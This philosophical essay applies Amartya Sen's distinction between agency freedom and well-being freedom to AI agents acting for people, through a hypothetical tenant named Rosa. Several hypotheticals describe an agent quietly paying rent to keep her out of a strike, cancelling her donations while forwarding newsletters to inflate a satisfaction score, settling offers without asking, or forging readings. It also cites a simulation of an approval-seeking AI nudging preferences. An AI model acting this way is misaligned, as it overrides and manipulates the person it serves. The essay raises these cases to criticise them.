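# Agency freedom, well-being freedom and ceding decisions to AI

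## What are agency freedom and well-being freedom?

Agency freedom and well-being freedom are concepts from the work of Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher. Well-being freedom is a person's freedom to achieve the things that make up their own well-being, such as health, shelter and company. Agency freedom is a person's freedom to achieve whatever goals they value and have reason to value, including goals that do not benefit them. Someone who spends her weekends clearing rubbish from a river she will never swim in is using her agency freedom, and the work may reduce her own well-being.

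Both concepts belong to the capability approach, a framework Sen pioneered in the 1970s for assessing how people's lives are going and how just their social arrangements are. Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, developed the other main version, which does not use Sen's distinction but includes self-determination in a list of capabilities that societies owe to every person. Much of the early work concerned poverty and development, but the distinction matters wherever someone else can look after a person's interests at least as well as that person can. AI agents, software that carries out tasks for people with little supervision, may become able to do this in much of ordinary life.

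### Functionings and capabilities

A functioning is something a person actually is or does, such as being healthy or taking part in an election. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it up. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* (2017), gives a homely example. Her sister is going on a trip and invites her along, and she stays at home because she would rather do something else. She has the capability to go on the trip and lacks the functioning. (In Sen's early writings "capability" means the whole range of lives open to a person, so that each person has exactly one. Most later writers speak of a person's many capabilities, which is easier to follow.)

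Real freedom requires more than formal freedom. A citizen has the formal freedom to vote if she has the legal right and nobody stops her, but she lacks the capability if the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport. That example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), which also retells a case from Sen's 1979 lecture "Equality of What?", where he argued against judging people's positions by their resources. Two people have the same resources, but one has a disability and uses a wheelchair. Comparing their incomes would miss two ways in which she is worse off. She can do less with what she has, because she can only go where wheelchairs can, and she has to pay for the wheelchair, which leaves her less money for everything else.

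In Sen's view, measuring satisfaction works no better. If the disabled woman is easily pleased and the other person is a grumbler, a policy of making them equally satisfied would give extra resources to the grumbler. Sen also documented that people living in deprivation tend to lower their expectations to cope, so their contentment is poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

Sen usually uses fasting to explain why we should count people's opportunities and not just how they end up. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may be equally undernourished, but fasting is "choosing to starve when one does have other options", in the words that Robeyns quotes.

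### The four ideas

Sen set out the second half of his scheme in his 1984 Dewey Lectures, published in the *Journal of Philosophy* as *Well-being, Agency and Freedom* (1985). We can see a person as someone whose life goes well or badly, or as someone with goals to pursue, and Sen holds that neither perspective can subsume the other. Within each perspective, he distinguishes what the person achieves from what they are free to achieve. This gives four ideas, which Keleher (2014), in *Sen and Nussbaum*, arranges roughly as follows.

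| | Well-being | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Achievement** | Well-being achievement: the functionings that make up the quality of the person's own life | Agency achievement: the realization of goals that the person has chosen and has reason to pursue |
| **Freedom** | Well-being freedom: the person's capabilities, or real opportunities to achieve those functionings | Agency freedom: the freedom to choose and bring about whatever the person values and has reason to value |

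The agency column includes self-interested goals as well as selfless ones. Most people's goals include their own health and comfort, so agency covers much of well-being along with other goals. Keleher's examples of agency goals range from being well-nourished to owning a sports car to protecting the environment. She does require that the goal be the person's own, so if I go along with my neighbour's plan only because it is his, its success is not an agency achievement of mine.

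Crocker (2009), in *Agency, functioning, and capability*, calls the distinction between agency and well-being fundamental to Sen's ethics and complains that people often neglect it. The distinction is easy to neglect because the two mostly rise and fall together in ordinary life. People generally feel better when the things they care about go well. Sen thought it likely, "possibly even inevitable", that an integrated person's well-being would respond to what she does as an agent.

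### How agency and well-being come apart

Alkire (2008), in *Concepts and Measures of Agency*, imagines a person who volunteers late into the evening at a homeless shelter. The work advances her goals but leaves her tired and anxious, so her agency achievement goes up while parts of her well-being go down. Sen uses "commitment" to mean acting on a goal or principle even when doing so does not serve one's own welfare.

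In a rescue, the two freedoms can diverge, as can the two achievements. Suppose a woman can walk home by the main road or by the canal. If she takes the road, she gets home dry, eats supper and never hears about the stranger who fell in the water. If she takes the canal path, she arrives just as he falls, and she can swim. Her agency freedom is greater on the canal path because she can now save a life, which she values far above a quiet supper. Her well-being will almost certainly be lower. If she goes in, she will be cold and frightened and may get hurt. If she walks on, she can still have supper, but not an untroubled one. Her well-being freedom is therefore smaller too, because the best evening now open to her, judged only by how it goes for her, is worse than the one she could have had by taking the road.

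Many people in her place would still be glad they had come by the canal. Someone who thinks we need only the concept of well-being could argue from this that the rescue must have been good for her, all things considered. But if everything a person cares about counts as part of her well-being, we can no longer use the word to describe how her own life is going, and we have no way to describe a sacrifice.

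A person can also have high well-being with little agency. Hicks (2004), in *Inequalities, Agency, and Well-being*, recalls Sen's contrast between an agent, who acts and brings about change, and a patient, whom others act upon for the patient's benefit. The patient may do very well, but Sen thinks agency has value in itself, beyond the good results it tends to have.

The distinction between agency freedom and well-being freedom is blurry in places. *Maitreyee* (2013), a bulletin for capability researchers, calls it "notoriously difficult and misty", because the capability approach gives active choice a role in furthering a person's well-being as well as in pursuing other goals. The fasting example shows this. If choosing is part of what the faster is doing, and her fast is part of how her life is going, then some of her agency is already part of her well-being. The distinction still holds,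 since the woman at the canal is better placed on one count and worse placed on the other, but a loss of choice can reduce either agency freedom or well-being freedom.

### Goals that people have reason to value

Sen does not count every wish toward agency freedom. The definition that Hicks quotes from the Dewey Lectures is very broad, covering "whatever goals or values he or she regards as important". One page later, in a passage that Alkire quotes, Sen narrows it by saying that not everything that appeals to a person has to count toward their agency freedom, and that assessing their aims and allegiances may be "important and exacting". By 1993, according to Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development*, he was describing agency goals as those that a person has reasons to adopt. The usual wording is now what people "value and have reason to value".

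That phrase requires that the person actually hold the goal and that the goal stand up to some scrutiny. The first condition stops others from crediting me with a goal that I ought to have but don't, and the second lets us set aside a passing urge.

It's less clear who does the scrutinizing. On Hicks's account, Sen wants individuals to decide for themselves what they value, and open public debate to settle which basic functionings a society should value. This division is sensible, but it provides no test for hard cases. A guardian, a government or a piece of software could discount most of what I want on the ground that I have no good reason to want it. The most natural reading of Sen rules out at least the worst of this. An assessor might disqualify one of my goals, but could not replace it with another and call the result my agency, because I would not hold the new goal.

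The condition has other drawbacks. Alkire points out that if we define agency to exclude evil, we cannot use the concept to study oppression, cruelty or theft, all of which involve people pursuing their goals very effectively. She also finds the condition hard to apply to young children, who may defiantly not value going to school. Capability theorists make a parallel argument about the term "capability". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a researcher who studies domestic violence needs to be able to say that some husbands have the capability to commit it. A definition limited to valuable capabilities rules that out. Robeyns and others therefore prefer to count all capabilities first and evaluate them afterwards.

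These are serious objections to "reason to value" as a general tool for social science. They matter less when we ask what somebody has lost, since we then want to separate losses that matter from losses that don't. Most people could give up, without regret, the choice between two equally good brands of washing liquid, an example that goes back to the philosopher Bernard Williams.

### Opportunity and process

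Sen also distinguishes two aspects of freedom. The opportunity aspect concerns our ability to achieve what we value, and the process aspect concerns how that achievement comes about.

Sen's *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005) illustrates the difference with a woman, Natasha, who would choose to go out for the evening, but someone orders her to go out. She does what she would have done anyway, yet Sen sees a clear violation of her freedom, first in the process, because someone is forcing the action on her. The opportunity aspect may suffer too, since she may value having a free choice. It would suffer more if she were ordered to do something she would not have chosen.

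Keleher moves the example to a polling station, where armed supporters of Candidate X force a woman to vote for X, whom she already meant to vote for. Keleher denies that the vote is an agency achievement, and expects the coercion to offset or outweigh any satisfaction the woman takes in having voted for X.

Alkire pairs the opportunity aspect of freedom with capabilities and the process aspect with agency. Keleher finds both aspects within agency freedom, and her reading seems to fit Sen's definition better. When the only bus to the river stops running, the volunteer loses some agency freedom because she has lost an opportunity, though nobody has forced her to do anything. Assessing anyone's agency freedom therefore means asking both which goals are within reach and how the person comes to reach them.

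### The case of Rosa

Suppose Rosa is fifty-six, has high blood pressure and rents a flat in a block with failing boilers. A year ago she gave an AI agent access to her bank account, calendar and email, with a general instruction to look after things. To cede a decision is to let an AI system settle a matter that a person or group would otherwise have settled, and Rosa has ceded many. The agent manages her spending, books her medical appointments and chooses where her donations go. It also reads the tenants' association's notices, sends comments in her name and votes in the online ballots. She can switch it off at any time, but she hasn't. A year later, she has savings for the first time in a decade, her blood pressure is down, her donations do more good per dollar, and the landlord has replaced the boilers.

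The medical appointments almost entirely concern Rosa's well-being. Being healthy is a functioning, and she is now healthier. Her well-being freedom has probably grown too, since good health gives her more options, provided she can still cancel an appointment or refuse a treatment. The appointments bear on her agency mainly because her health is one of her goals.

Rosa's spending falls into more than one category. Cheaper bills and a full fridge are well-being achievements, and the savings add to her well-being freedom because she could now afford to visit her sister or change jobs. But Rosa used to avoid one supermarket because of how it treats its staff, and she paid more to shop elsewhere, which was a commitment in Sen's sense. If the agent shops at that supermarket because the prices are lower, Rosa is slightly better off, but one of her agency goals is not being met, possibly without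 her knowing.

The donations are the clearest case of agency, since Rosa doesn't expect to benefit from them. Whether her agency achievement has risen depends on her goal. If she wanted to relieve as much suffering as possible, it has risen, at least if success that comes through the AI agent counts as hers. If she wanted to support the hospice that nursed her mother, and the agent has moved the money to a more cost-effective charity, it has fallen, however much good the money now does.

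The tenants' association involves all four ideas. Rosa's own warm flat is a well-being achievement, and her neighbours' warm flats are an agency goal beyond her own well-being. Taking part in the life of a community is also a functioning, and Rosa has stopped doing it, so her well-being achievement is lower in that respect. As for the two freedoms, she is still free to go to a meeting and speak. Robeyns suggests treating capabilities as more or less robust, according to how likely the person is to succeed if she tries. Nobody has taken away Rosa's freedom to argue about the boilers, but after a year without reading a single notice, it may be much less robust than it was.

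Nobody has given Rosa orders either, so she is not in Natasha's position. She handed these matters over herself and can take them back. She has clearly given up a good deal of control, which means making the choice herself and directing how it is carried out. But she may have kept what Sen calls effective freedom, which requires that outcomes match what she would choose, and that they do so because she would choose it. If asked, she would say she is happy with the arrangement. That is some evidence, but Sen's remarks about lowered expectations are a reason not to treat it as decisive. What, if anything, has Rosa lost when her life goes better but she decides less?

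## What does an AI that maximizes people's welfare leave out?

Suppose the developer of Rosa's agent scores it on her health, her savings and her reported satisfaction. All of these matter to her, and an agent that improved them would do her a lot of good. But some of Rosa's goals have little to do with her own welfare, and in 1977 Sen explained why a theory built around welfare tends to leave such goals out.

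### Sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) attacked the assumption, common in economics, that people always pursue their own interests. He distinguished sympathy from commitment. Sympathy is concern for others that directly affects your own welfare. Commitment, as he first defined it, means choosing something that you expect to leave you worse off than an available alternative would. You feel sympathy if knowing that other people are being tortured makes you sick. You show commitment if that knowledge doesn't make you feel any worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

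Sen thought that acting on sympathy is in an important sense egoistic, because the helper takes pleasure in other people's pleasure and so may gain by helping. Peacock (2019) qualifies this in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, noting that a person can expect to feel better after helping someone without that being her reason for helping. He also argues that we should tell sympathy from commitment by the person's reason for choosing, not by the welfare she expects. On his reading, someone who joins a picket line because the cause is just acts on a commitment even if she has a wonderful day there.

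If people sometimes act on commitments, we can't safely infer from someone's choosing A over B that A makes her better off, as economists often do. Her choice may reflect what Sen, quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), calls "a compromise among a variety of considerations", with personal welfare only one of them. Rosa's bank statement would show the same forty dollars a month going to the hospice whether she gave because it cheers her up, because she promised her mother, or because she thinks hospices ought to exist.

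### The rent strike

Rosa's block now has new boilers. Suppose the landlord also owns the block across the road, where the heating still fails most weeks, and the tenants' association calls a rent strike until he fixes it. Rosa believes in the strike, but her own flat is warm, so she has nothing to gain. If she joins, she risks legal costs and an eviction notice, and she will probably sleep badly.

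An agent that maximizes the developer's score has reason to keep her out of the strike, because the strike endangers her savings and the stress is bad for her blood pressure. So the agent pays the rent on the first of the month, as it always has. It also has reason to cut her donations, since each forty-dollar donation reduces her savings and does nothing for her health.

Only the satisfaction rating could change this. If Rosa is visibly happier when the hospice newsletter arrives, the agent has a reason to keep giving, and if she would enjoy the company of other strikers, it has some reason to let her join. But the rating mostly captures sympathy, and it also counts happiness that rests on a false belief about how others are doing. Peacock points out that such happiness isn't sympathy in Sen's sense, which connects one person's welfare with another's actual welfare. The agent could therefore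 raise its score by cancelling the donation and continuing to forward the newsletter. Rosa is committed to the hospice, and the cancelled donation would set it back even if she never found out.

The developer might add a term for the good that Rosa does. That would account for some donations, but probably not for the strike. In the essay's closing paragraphs, which the blog post *Rational Fools* (2007) reproduces, Sen rejects the idea that people must be either egoists or followers of a universal morality. Many commitments are to groups in between, such as a class or a community. Rosa wants to stand with these tenants against this landlord. An agent that weighed everyone's welfare impartially might advise her to pay the rent, work some overtime and send the money to a malaria charity. That could well do more good, but the agent's calculations would still leave out her goal.

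### Does welfare already include everything she wants?

A defender of welfare maximization can reply that the developer just measured the wrong thing. According to a desire theory of welfare, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Rosa wants the strike to succeed, so its success would be good for her, and an agent that truly maximized her welfare would take it into account. If so, we don't need a separate idea of agency to explain what went wrong.

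This is a serious objection, but for some practical purposes it may not matter who is right, because Sen and the desire theorist would both tell the developer to discard the score. They disagree about what should replace it, and that matters when a person would have to give up a great deal to get what she wants.

Suppose Rosa loses her flat because of the strike, but she knew this would happen and would make the same choice again. In 1980 the philosopher Mark Overvold argued that if our welfare consists in getting what we most want, all things considered, then nobody can knowingly and willingly sacrifice their own welfare. Rosa did what she most wanted to do, so on this theory she is better off for having done it.

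Chris Heathwood, a defender of desire theories, replied in 2011 that we should measure a person's welfare by adding up how well all her desires are satisfied over her life, not just the strongest one when she chooses. Joining the strike may be what Rosa most wants in October, but losing her home will frustrate many later desires for sleep, heat and somewhere to put up her sister. So she did make a sacrifice. This seems to me an effective reply to Overvold, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to use desire theory to defend a welfare-maximizing AI. On Heathwood's view, what is best for Rosa differs from what she would choose knowing the consequences, and an AI that maximized her welfare would keep her out of the strike.

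Desires about distant strangers cause a different problem. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease. He comes to strongly want the stranger to recover, and they never meet again. Later, without Parfit knowing, the stranger is cured. If every satisfied desire adds to our welfare, the cure makes Parfit's life go better, which is hard to believe.

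The obvious repair is to count only desires about one's own life. But Rosa's wish that the families across the road have heating is mostly about their lives, so this version of the theory excludes it, and an agent that maximized her welfare in this sense would ignore it. A desire theorist can instead count all desires. That would include all of Rosa's goals, but, as with the rescue at the canal, we could no longer describe a sacrifice as a loss of welfare, and an agent could sincerely report that Rosa's welfare had gone up even though it had lost her the flat.

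### Where goals drop out of an AI's objective

Developers often train an AI system on evidence of what people like, and rarely program it with a theory of welfare. In a common method, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and the developer trains the system to score well on those predictions, which serve as a learned reward. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) describe the general target as the action with the highest expected human evaluation, given what the person intends. They emphasize that such a system optimizes for the approval of an evaluator, or of a model of one, which may not match what is good for people.

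This formula doesn't exclude commitments, since a rater could give high marks to an answer that helps someone organize a rent strike. Information about commitments is lost earlier, when raters turn their reasons into marks. A rater might prefer an answer because it seems kinder, more useful, more honest or just more pleasant to read, and the comparison records only the preference. Raters are also usually strangers to Rosa and judge short exchanges, so they have little chance to notice what she has promised and to whom.

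Sen had a similar complaint about economics. In a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he objects that economists assign each person a single preference ordering and expect it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, summarize her idea of what should be done and describe what she actually does. He writes that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". Sen proposed a richer structure that includes rankings of preference orderings. Rosa, for example, might rank paying the rent above striking but think it would be better if she ranked them the other way round.

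Stated preferences keep more of this information, because Rosa can tell the agent that she wants to strike. If the agent treats her words as an instruction, it keeps her goal, but it may still lose that goal if it treats them as evidence of what would make her happy and then pursues her happiness. Satisfaction ratings lose the information as soon as the developer collects them, because Rosa can only report how she feels about what she knows.

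In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and a colleague criticized the broader assumption. They argued that preferences don't adequately represent human values, and that developers should align AI systems with standards suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant. The people affected would negotiate these standards. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Joe Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and others, calls for models that can tell enduring values from fleeting preferences. That would help, but it wouldn't be enough for Rosa, because her wish to stay healthy is as enduring as her commitment to her neighbours. Her agent would also need to know which of her values concern her own life.

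### Two formal models of a person's goals

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use the capability approach to define when an AI system assists someone. A person's resources, characteristics and society together determine which combinations of functionings she can achieve, and the set of these combinations is her freedom. They evaluate this set by whether it contains at least one life that meets a minimum threshold for every basic capability, such as health or affiliation, and by how well the lives in it serve the person's own considered values.

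London and Heidari distinguish a person's considered values from passing preferences. A passing preference is good enough for picking a pencil to sign a form, but they call it a breakdown in agency when a momentous choice goes against the person's considered values. They also do not reduce those values to a single number. They grade each possible life separately on each of the person's goals, so some lives are neither better nor worse than others.

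Suppose Rosa's goals are security and standing by her neighbours, and she would grade her options like this.

| | Security | Standing by her neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay the rent** | 8 | 2 |
| **Join the strike** | 4 | 9 |

Neither option beats the other, so both belong to what London and Heidari call her maximal set, the lives that no available alternative improves on. They set two conditions that an AI system's treatment of her must meet to be permissible. The system must leave her at least one life above all the basic thresholds. For every life in her maximal set, it must also leave her an option at least as good on each of her goals. An agent that pays the rent before she can withhold it meets the first condition but not the second, because none of her remaining options scores at least 4 on security and at least 9 on standing by her neighbours.

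If we delete the right-hand column, the strike is simply worse than paying the rent, and the agent may now remove it as an option. The model therefore protects Rosa only if somebody has included her commitment among her goals.

If the model includes a commitment, it protects that commitment even against someone with good intentions. London and Heidari imagine two friends talking on a subway platform. One wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that he steps onto a downtown train, and the other pulls him off. They think such paternalism is justified only if the person intervening knows what his friend would choose on reflection, the friend is missing a relevant fact, there is no way to tell him in time, and the intervention doesn't harm him more than the mistake would. Their other example is software that a person installs while sober to stop herself from sending drunken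 messages. Rosa's agent can't defend intervening in this way, because she already knows the risks of striking, and the agent can message her if it thinks she has missed something.

The model has more trouble with goals that lie outside Rosa's life, because her values grade only combinations of her own functionings. If she is and does exactly the same things in two futures, both get the same grades, even if the families across the road are warm in one and cold in the other. We could make success part of what she does by describing her functioning as "getting the boilers replaced", but this works only if she is among those who get them replaced. London and Heidari understand a person's well-being as the pursuit of her own life plan, so they may not regard the identical grades as a defect. On Sen's view they are one, because Rosa's agency goals can include what happens to those families.

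Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to protect human agency as a separate objective. They argue that a system rewarded for approval will tend to make people easier to please, even if it is truthful and has no goals of its own. In one of their simulations, a person chooses among four actions with the same average reward, and outside influences randomly shift how much the person values each action. Over 10,000 choices, the person keeps using all four. The researchers then add an AI that recommends the action it expects the person to value most and slightly increases how much the person values that action. Each increase is 1/200 the size of the random influences, but the person ends up choosing a single action almost all the time.

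This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the random influences tend to cancel out while the AI's nudges add up. It shows that a consistent weak push can overwhelm much stronger noise, but not how consistently real AI systems push or how much people resist.

To prevent this kind of loss, Mitelut and colleagues propose a measure of agency. They list the goals available to a person, give each a value that reflects its usefulness and the person's capacity to achieve it, and add up the values. The measure penalizes any action that lowers the value of a goal, so a large gain in one goal can't easily make up for the destruction of another. The full version also includes the goals of everyone else affected. The AI then maximizes expected approval and this measure together.

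The researchers limit the list to goals that promote well-being, "for simplicity", which leaves out Rosa's strike. If the strike were on her list, paying the rent automatically would reduce its value and trigger the penalty. With the strike off the list, her measured agency goes up, because her savings are safer and none of her listed goals loses value. The full version may count some harm to the families across the road, since heating is presumably one of their goals. But it counts this as a loss to them, and still leaves out Rosa's loss of a goal she had adopted.

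Adding the strike to the list would not be enough to remove the restriction, because the formula values each goal by its contribution to the person's long-term well-being. A goal that is bad for Rosa would count for little or nothing. The researchers define agency as the future availability of options that lead to well-being. They cite Sen and say this definition is broadly consistent with the capability approach, but it is much closer to his well-being freedom than to his agency freedom. In a footnote, they even suggest that an AI that chose people's goals for them might promote human well-being better than one that carried out their intentions.

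### What developers ask of their models

The major developers' guidelines define users' interests more broadly. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider what users want right now and the deeper goals behind their requests. It separately asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and to give weight to their long-term flourishing. If a legal activity is dangerous only to the user, Anthropic tells Claude to lean towards the user's autonomy.

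The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put more emphasis on freedom. They describe the assistant as a tool for empowering people and aim to maximize users' autonomy within the limits of safety. They address users' well-being largely by restricting the assistant's own conduct, for example with a rule against flattering users.

The constitution gives an agent more reason to warn Rosa that the strike might be bad for her blood pressure, as a good friend would. But it also gives the agent a reason to weigh her health against her goals, which it could do badly. The Model Spec leaves less room for that mistake, but an assistant that mainly follows instructions depends more on users saying what they want. Neither document guarantees how a model will behave, since training may reward something else.

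If Rosa told her agent that she wanted to withhold her rent, and doing so was legal where she lives, both documents would support helping her. But she has told only a neighbour. Unless the agent asks her before the rent is due on the first, it will have to guess whether the strike is one of her goals.

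## If AI brings about what people value, has their agency succeeded?

Suppose the AI agent does ask, and Rosa replies that she wants the families across the road to have heating. The AI finds a quicker method than a rent strike. It collects temperature readings from the tenants, compares them with the housing code and files a complaint with the city's inspector, who orders the landlord to replace the boilers. By the end of November the radiators are warm and the tenants' association has called off the strike. Rosa has what she asked for, and all she did to get it was send a short reply to the AI's question.

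### Two kinds of success

In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen distinguishes two kinds of agency success. A person has realized agency success when the things they value come about, whoever brings them about. They have instrumental agency success when those things come about through their own efforts or participation. Sen's examples are a country's independence and the ending of famine. If I want my country to become independent and it does, I have realized agency success "irrespective of the part I manage to personally play" (quoted in Keleher). I have instrumental agency success only if I played some part, perhaps by marching or printing leaflets.

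Sen treats realized success as broader than instrumental success. Anything I value and help bring about counts as both, but a famine I want to end may end without my help, which is only a realized success. What I value may also include taking part. If I want to help free my country, and others free it while I am abroad, I have only some of what I wanted. How far an AI system can succeed on someone's behalf therefore depends on exactly what that person wants.

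### A cure, a campaign and a novel

A person may want something to happen, or want it to happen partly through her, or want to do it herself.

A man whose daughter has an incurable disease wants a cure and doesn't care who finds it. If an AI system designs a drug that works, he has everything he wanted, so his realized success is complete. He has no instrumental success unless he contributed in some way, such as by raising money for the research. A biologist who has spent twenty years on the same disease probably wants both a cure and to have helped find it. She would surely take the AI's cure tomorrow over her own in ten years. That shows the cure matters more to her, but her goal of helping to find it is still unmet.

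Suppose a woman wants to help save her town's library. An AI can draft the petition, work out which councillors might change their minds and perhaps win the vote, but it can't make it true that she helped. The most it can do is leave some of the work to her or make her work more effective. She doesn't have to do most of the work to have helped. *Reasoning about Development* (Wells, 2013), discussing Gandhi's 1932 fast against untouchability, counts among Gandhi's agency achievements a brief rapprochement with his rival B. R. Ambedkar, which Gandhi could hardly have achieved without Ambedkar.

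Her part does have to be real. If the AI had already secured the votes and then gave her a list of people to telephone, she might feel that she had helped, but her calls would have played no part in the result. It is harder to say what makes a part real. It seems enough that her calls were among the things that moved the councillors, even if the AI would have moved them anyway if she hadn't called. We can't require that the campaign would have failed without her, because by that standard hardly any voter has ever helped to elect anyone.

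Finally, take someone who wants to write a novel. An AI can give her a novel with her plot and her characters, possibly a better one than she would have written, but it can't make it true that she wrote it. Future models won't be able to either, because the limit comes from what she wants, not from what the software can do. The AI can still help her a great deal, for example by correcting her Portuguese dialogue or doing her tax return so that she has her Saturdays free. How much help she can accept depends on what she set out to do. She can use a ghostwriter and succeed completely if she only wants the world to know her grandmother's story, but to write a novel she has to choose most of the sentences herself.

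Sen's two kinds of success coincide for the novelist because she values writing the book herself. If an AI hands her a finished manuscript, she hasn't succeeded even by the broader measure. A stricter definition of agency wouldn't change that verdict, but it would change the verdict on the father, who wanted a result and got it without taking part.

An AI often can't tell from a request which of these goals a person has. Rosa mentioned only the heating in her reply, but she also wanted to stand with the tenants against their landlord. The AI met the goal she stated and ended the dispute before she could act on the other one.

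### Does agency require taking part?

Keleher thinks Sen is wrong to count every realized goal as a success for the person's agency. In her main example, Alex wants a chocolate cake, and Bailey bakes her one by mistake after picking up the wrong mix. In another version, Bailey believes Alex is dieting and bakes the cake to ruin her diet. Alex gets what she wanted in both cases, which Sen counts as realized agency success. Keleher finds it difficult to see why this should count as a measure of Alex's agency when Bailey did everything and the cake reflects no power that Alex has. Alex may be better off, but on Keleher's view that is a fact about her well-being.

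David Crocker, a philosopher of international development, puts participation at the centre of his version of the capability approach. According to Keleher, Crocker reads Sen as holding that people should decide their own actions, and emphasizes the contrast between deciding for yourself and having someone else decide for you. On Crocker's fuller account, a person exercises agency to the extent that she decides for herself and for reasons, has a role in the action, and thereby helps to change something in the world.

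Crocker also applies the contrast between agents and recipients to famine relief. In the *Introduction* to *Ethics of Global Development*, he criticizes the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in the 1970s that affluent people have a duty to aid the starving. Crocker agrees that there should be an ethics of aid, but objects that Singer cast rich countries and their citizens as the agents, and poor countries and their citizens as passive recipients. If foreign donors end a famine, the people who were starving have realized agency success, since they wanted it to end, but Crocker would want to know what part they had in ending it.

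Sen similarly contrasts agents with patients, and Rosa was a patient rather than an agent for much of her first year with the AI. It may seem odd that Sen also describes a kind of agency success that patients can have.

Wells argues that philosophers misread Sen when they treat agency and well-being as precisely defined concepts. Sen calls them aspects of a person, and each aspect directs our attention to certain kinds of information. Sen says that in the agency aspect we see the person as "a doer and a judge". We can extend Wells's reading to the two kinds of success. Realized success is information about how the world is going by the person's own judgment, and instrumental success is information about what she has done about it. If this extended reading is correct, Keleher is right that realized success needn't involve any exercise of agency, but Sen can still have good reason to record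 it.

Critics usually object that a participation requirement makes agency too demanding, because most of what anyone values depends on the work of strangers. Keleher herself points out that she meets more of her goals because the postal service decides how to route her letters, and that she would gain nothing by choosing the trucks and airports. A strict requirement would also produce some strange comparisons. Someone who cares about distant famines would do badly as an agent however many of them ended, while someone whose ambitions were limited to his own garden might do very well. People too ill or frail to do much for themselves would also score poorly, even if they made every important decision about their lives.

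Keleher and Crocker can answer most of this. Keleher's instrumental success requires only some role, and posting a letter counts as one. Someone too frail to act can still decide. The requirement also doesn't imply that the father has failed at anything. His daughter has the cure he wanted for her, but he didn't bring it about.

The dispute is partly about what to call "agency", but that choice matters when someone measures it. A developer that counted every fulfilled wish as agency could report that its users' agency had risen as they stopped doing anything. The developer could avoid this by reporting the two kinds of success separately, but it would then have to decide what counts as taking part. If a very small role is enough, typing one sentence to an AI might count.

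### What if people asked for the result?

It is natural to think that Rosa's request makes the AI's success hers. A request is an act, after all, and the heating came on because she made it. (If the AI had already filed the complaint when it wrote to her, her reply would have contributed nothing.)

Keleher's examples show how hard it is to classify a bare request. Someone who lobbies politicians for peace and gets it has instrumental success. Someone whose representative works for peace because she knows her constituents want it has only effective freedom, which Keleher ranks lower, even if the constituents told her directly. But lobbying mostly means telling representatives what you want. The lobbyist is more persistent and makes more of the decisions along the way, so the two cases seem to differ in degree.

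To see what the answer depends on, we can vary how much of the goal, the plan and the execution comes from Rosa. The last two columns give my verdicts on her goal of getting heating for the other block.

| What happens | Goal | Plan | Execution | Realized success | Instrumental success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord replaces the boilers to get a tax credit | Rosa | Landlord | Landlord | Yes | None |
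| Rosa asks for heating and the AI does the rest | Rosa | AI | AI | Yes | Slight |
| Rosa chooses the complaint from three plans that the AI offers | Rosa | Both | AI | Yes | Moderate |
| Rosa works out the complaint and the AI files it | Rosa | Rosa | AI | Yes | Substantial |
| The AI writes a speech and Rosa gives it to the city council, which acts | Rosa | AI | Rosa | Yes | Depends on whether she has made the plan her own |
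| The AI proposes everything and Rosa taps "approve" | AI | AI | AI | Only if she comes to value the result | Slight at most |

For a goal like this one, it usually matters little who carries out the plan. If Rosa worked out what to argue and which evidence to use, the AI can type and send the complaint without making any real difference. Someone can also carry out a plan without deciding much of it, as in the case of the speech. Rosa has adopted the plan if she has thought about the speech, agrees with it and could answer questions afterwards, but if she is reading words off her phone, she is mostly voicing what the AI decided.

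The plan matters more, because many questions about what a person values come up only while someone is pursuing the goal. Suppose the landlord offers to replace the boilers at once if the tenants drop their claim to a refund of last winter's rent. Rosa's request for heating doesn't settle whether having it now is worth more than the refund. If the AI accepts the offer without asking her, it has decided part of the goal as well as the plan. A person who sets only the goal may therefore leave more of it to the AI than she realizes.

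A goal the AI proposes can still become Rosa's own. People get many of their goals from others, and Rosa would never have thought of a rent strike if the tenants' association hadn't called one. The goal is hers if she came to care about the heating, but not if she just tapped the button to clear the notification. If she never cared, nobody has achieved a goal of hers, and she lacks even realized success.

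Very general requests raise a different difficulty. Rosa wanted a warm flat, so the new boilers in her own block gave her realized success. But her original instruction to look after things would have covered almost anything the AI did, so it does little to explain how this particular result came from her. She can take little credit for the boilers, just as a shareholder who pays no attention to a company can take little credit for its new factory.

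We can check these verdicts by thinking about blame. Alkire recounts Sen's discussion of a case from Bernard Williams, in which Jim must either watch a bandit kill twenty people or kill one of them himself and save the others. Onlookers can simply be glad if Jim saves the others, but Sen thinks Jim has to take serious note of having killed someone. Alkire reads this as a point about how we assess situations, not about agency itself. Still, it would be strange if people's part in events mattered when they did harm but never when they did good. Suppose Rosa's AI had forged the temperature readings. Rosa would bear some responsibility for letting it act without checking on it, but she wouldn't be a forger. If her one short reply doesn't make the forgery hers, it doesn't make an honest, well-argued complaint hers either.

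## Are people free when AI decides as they would have chosen?

Rosa's short reply did little to bring about the new boilers across the road, so they were only slightly her achievement, but she may still have been free in the matter. In "Liberty and Social Choice" (1983), Sen describes an unconscious patient who had wanted to avoid a certain treatment. The doctors respect that preference, though they think going without the treatment will lower the patient's chances of recovery. Sen thinks this serves the patient's liberty well, even though the patient chooses nothing while unconscious. He writes that "to see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate", a passage the philosopher Philip Pettit quotes in *Capability and Freedom* (2001).

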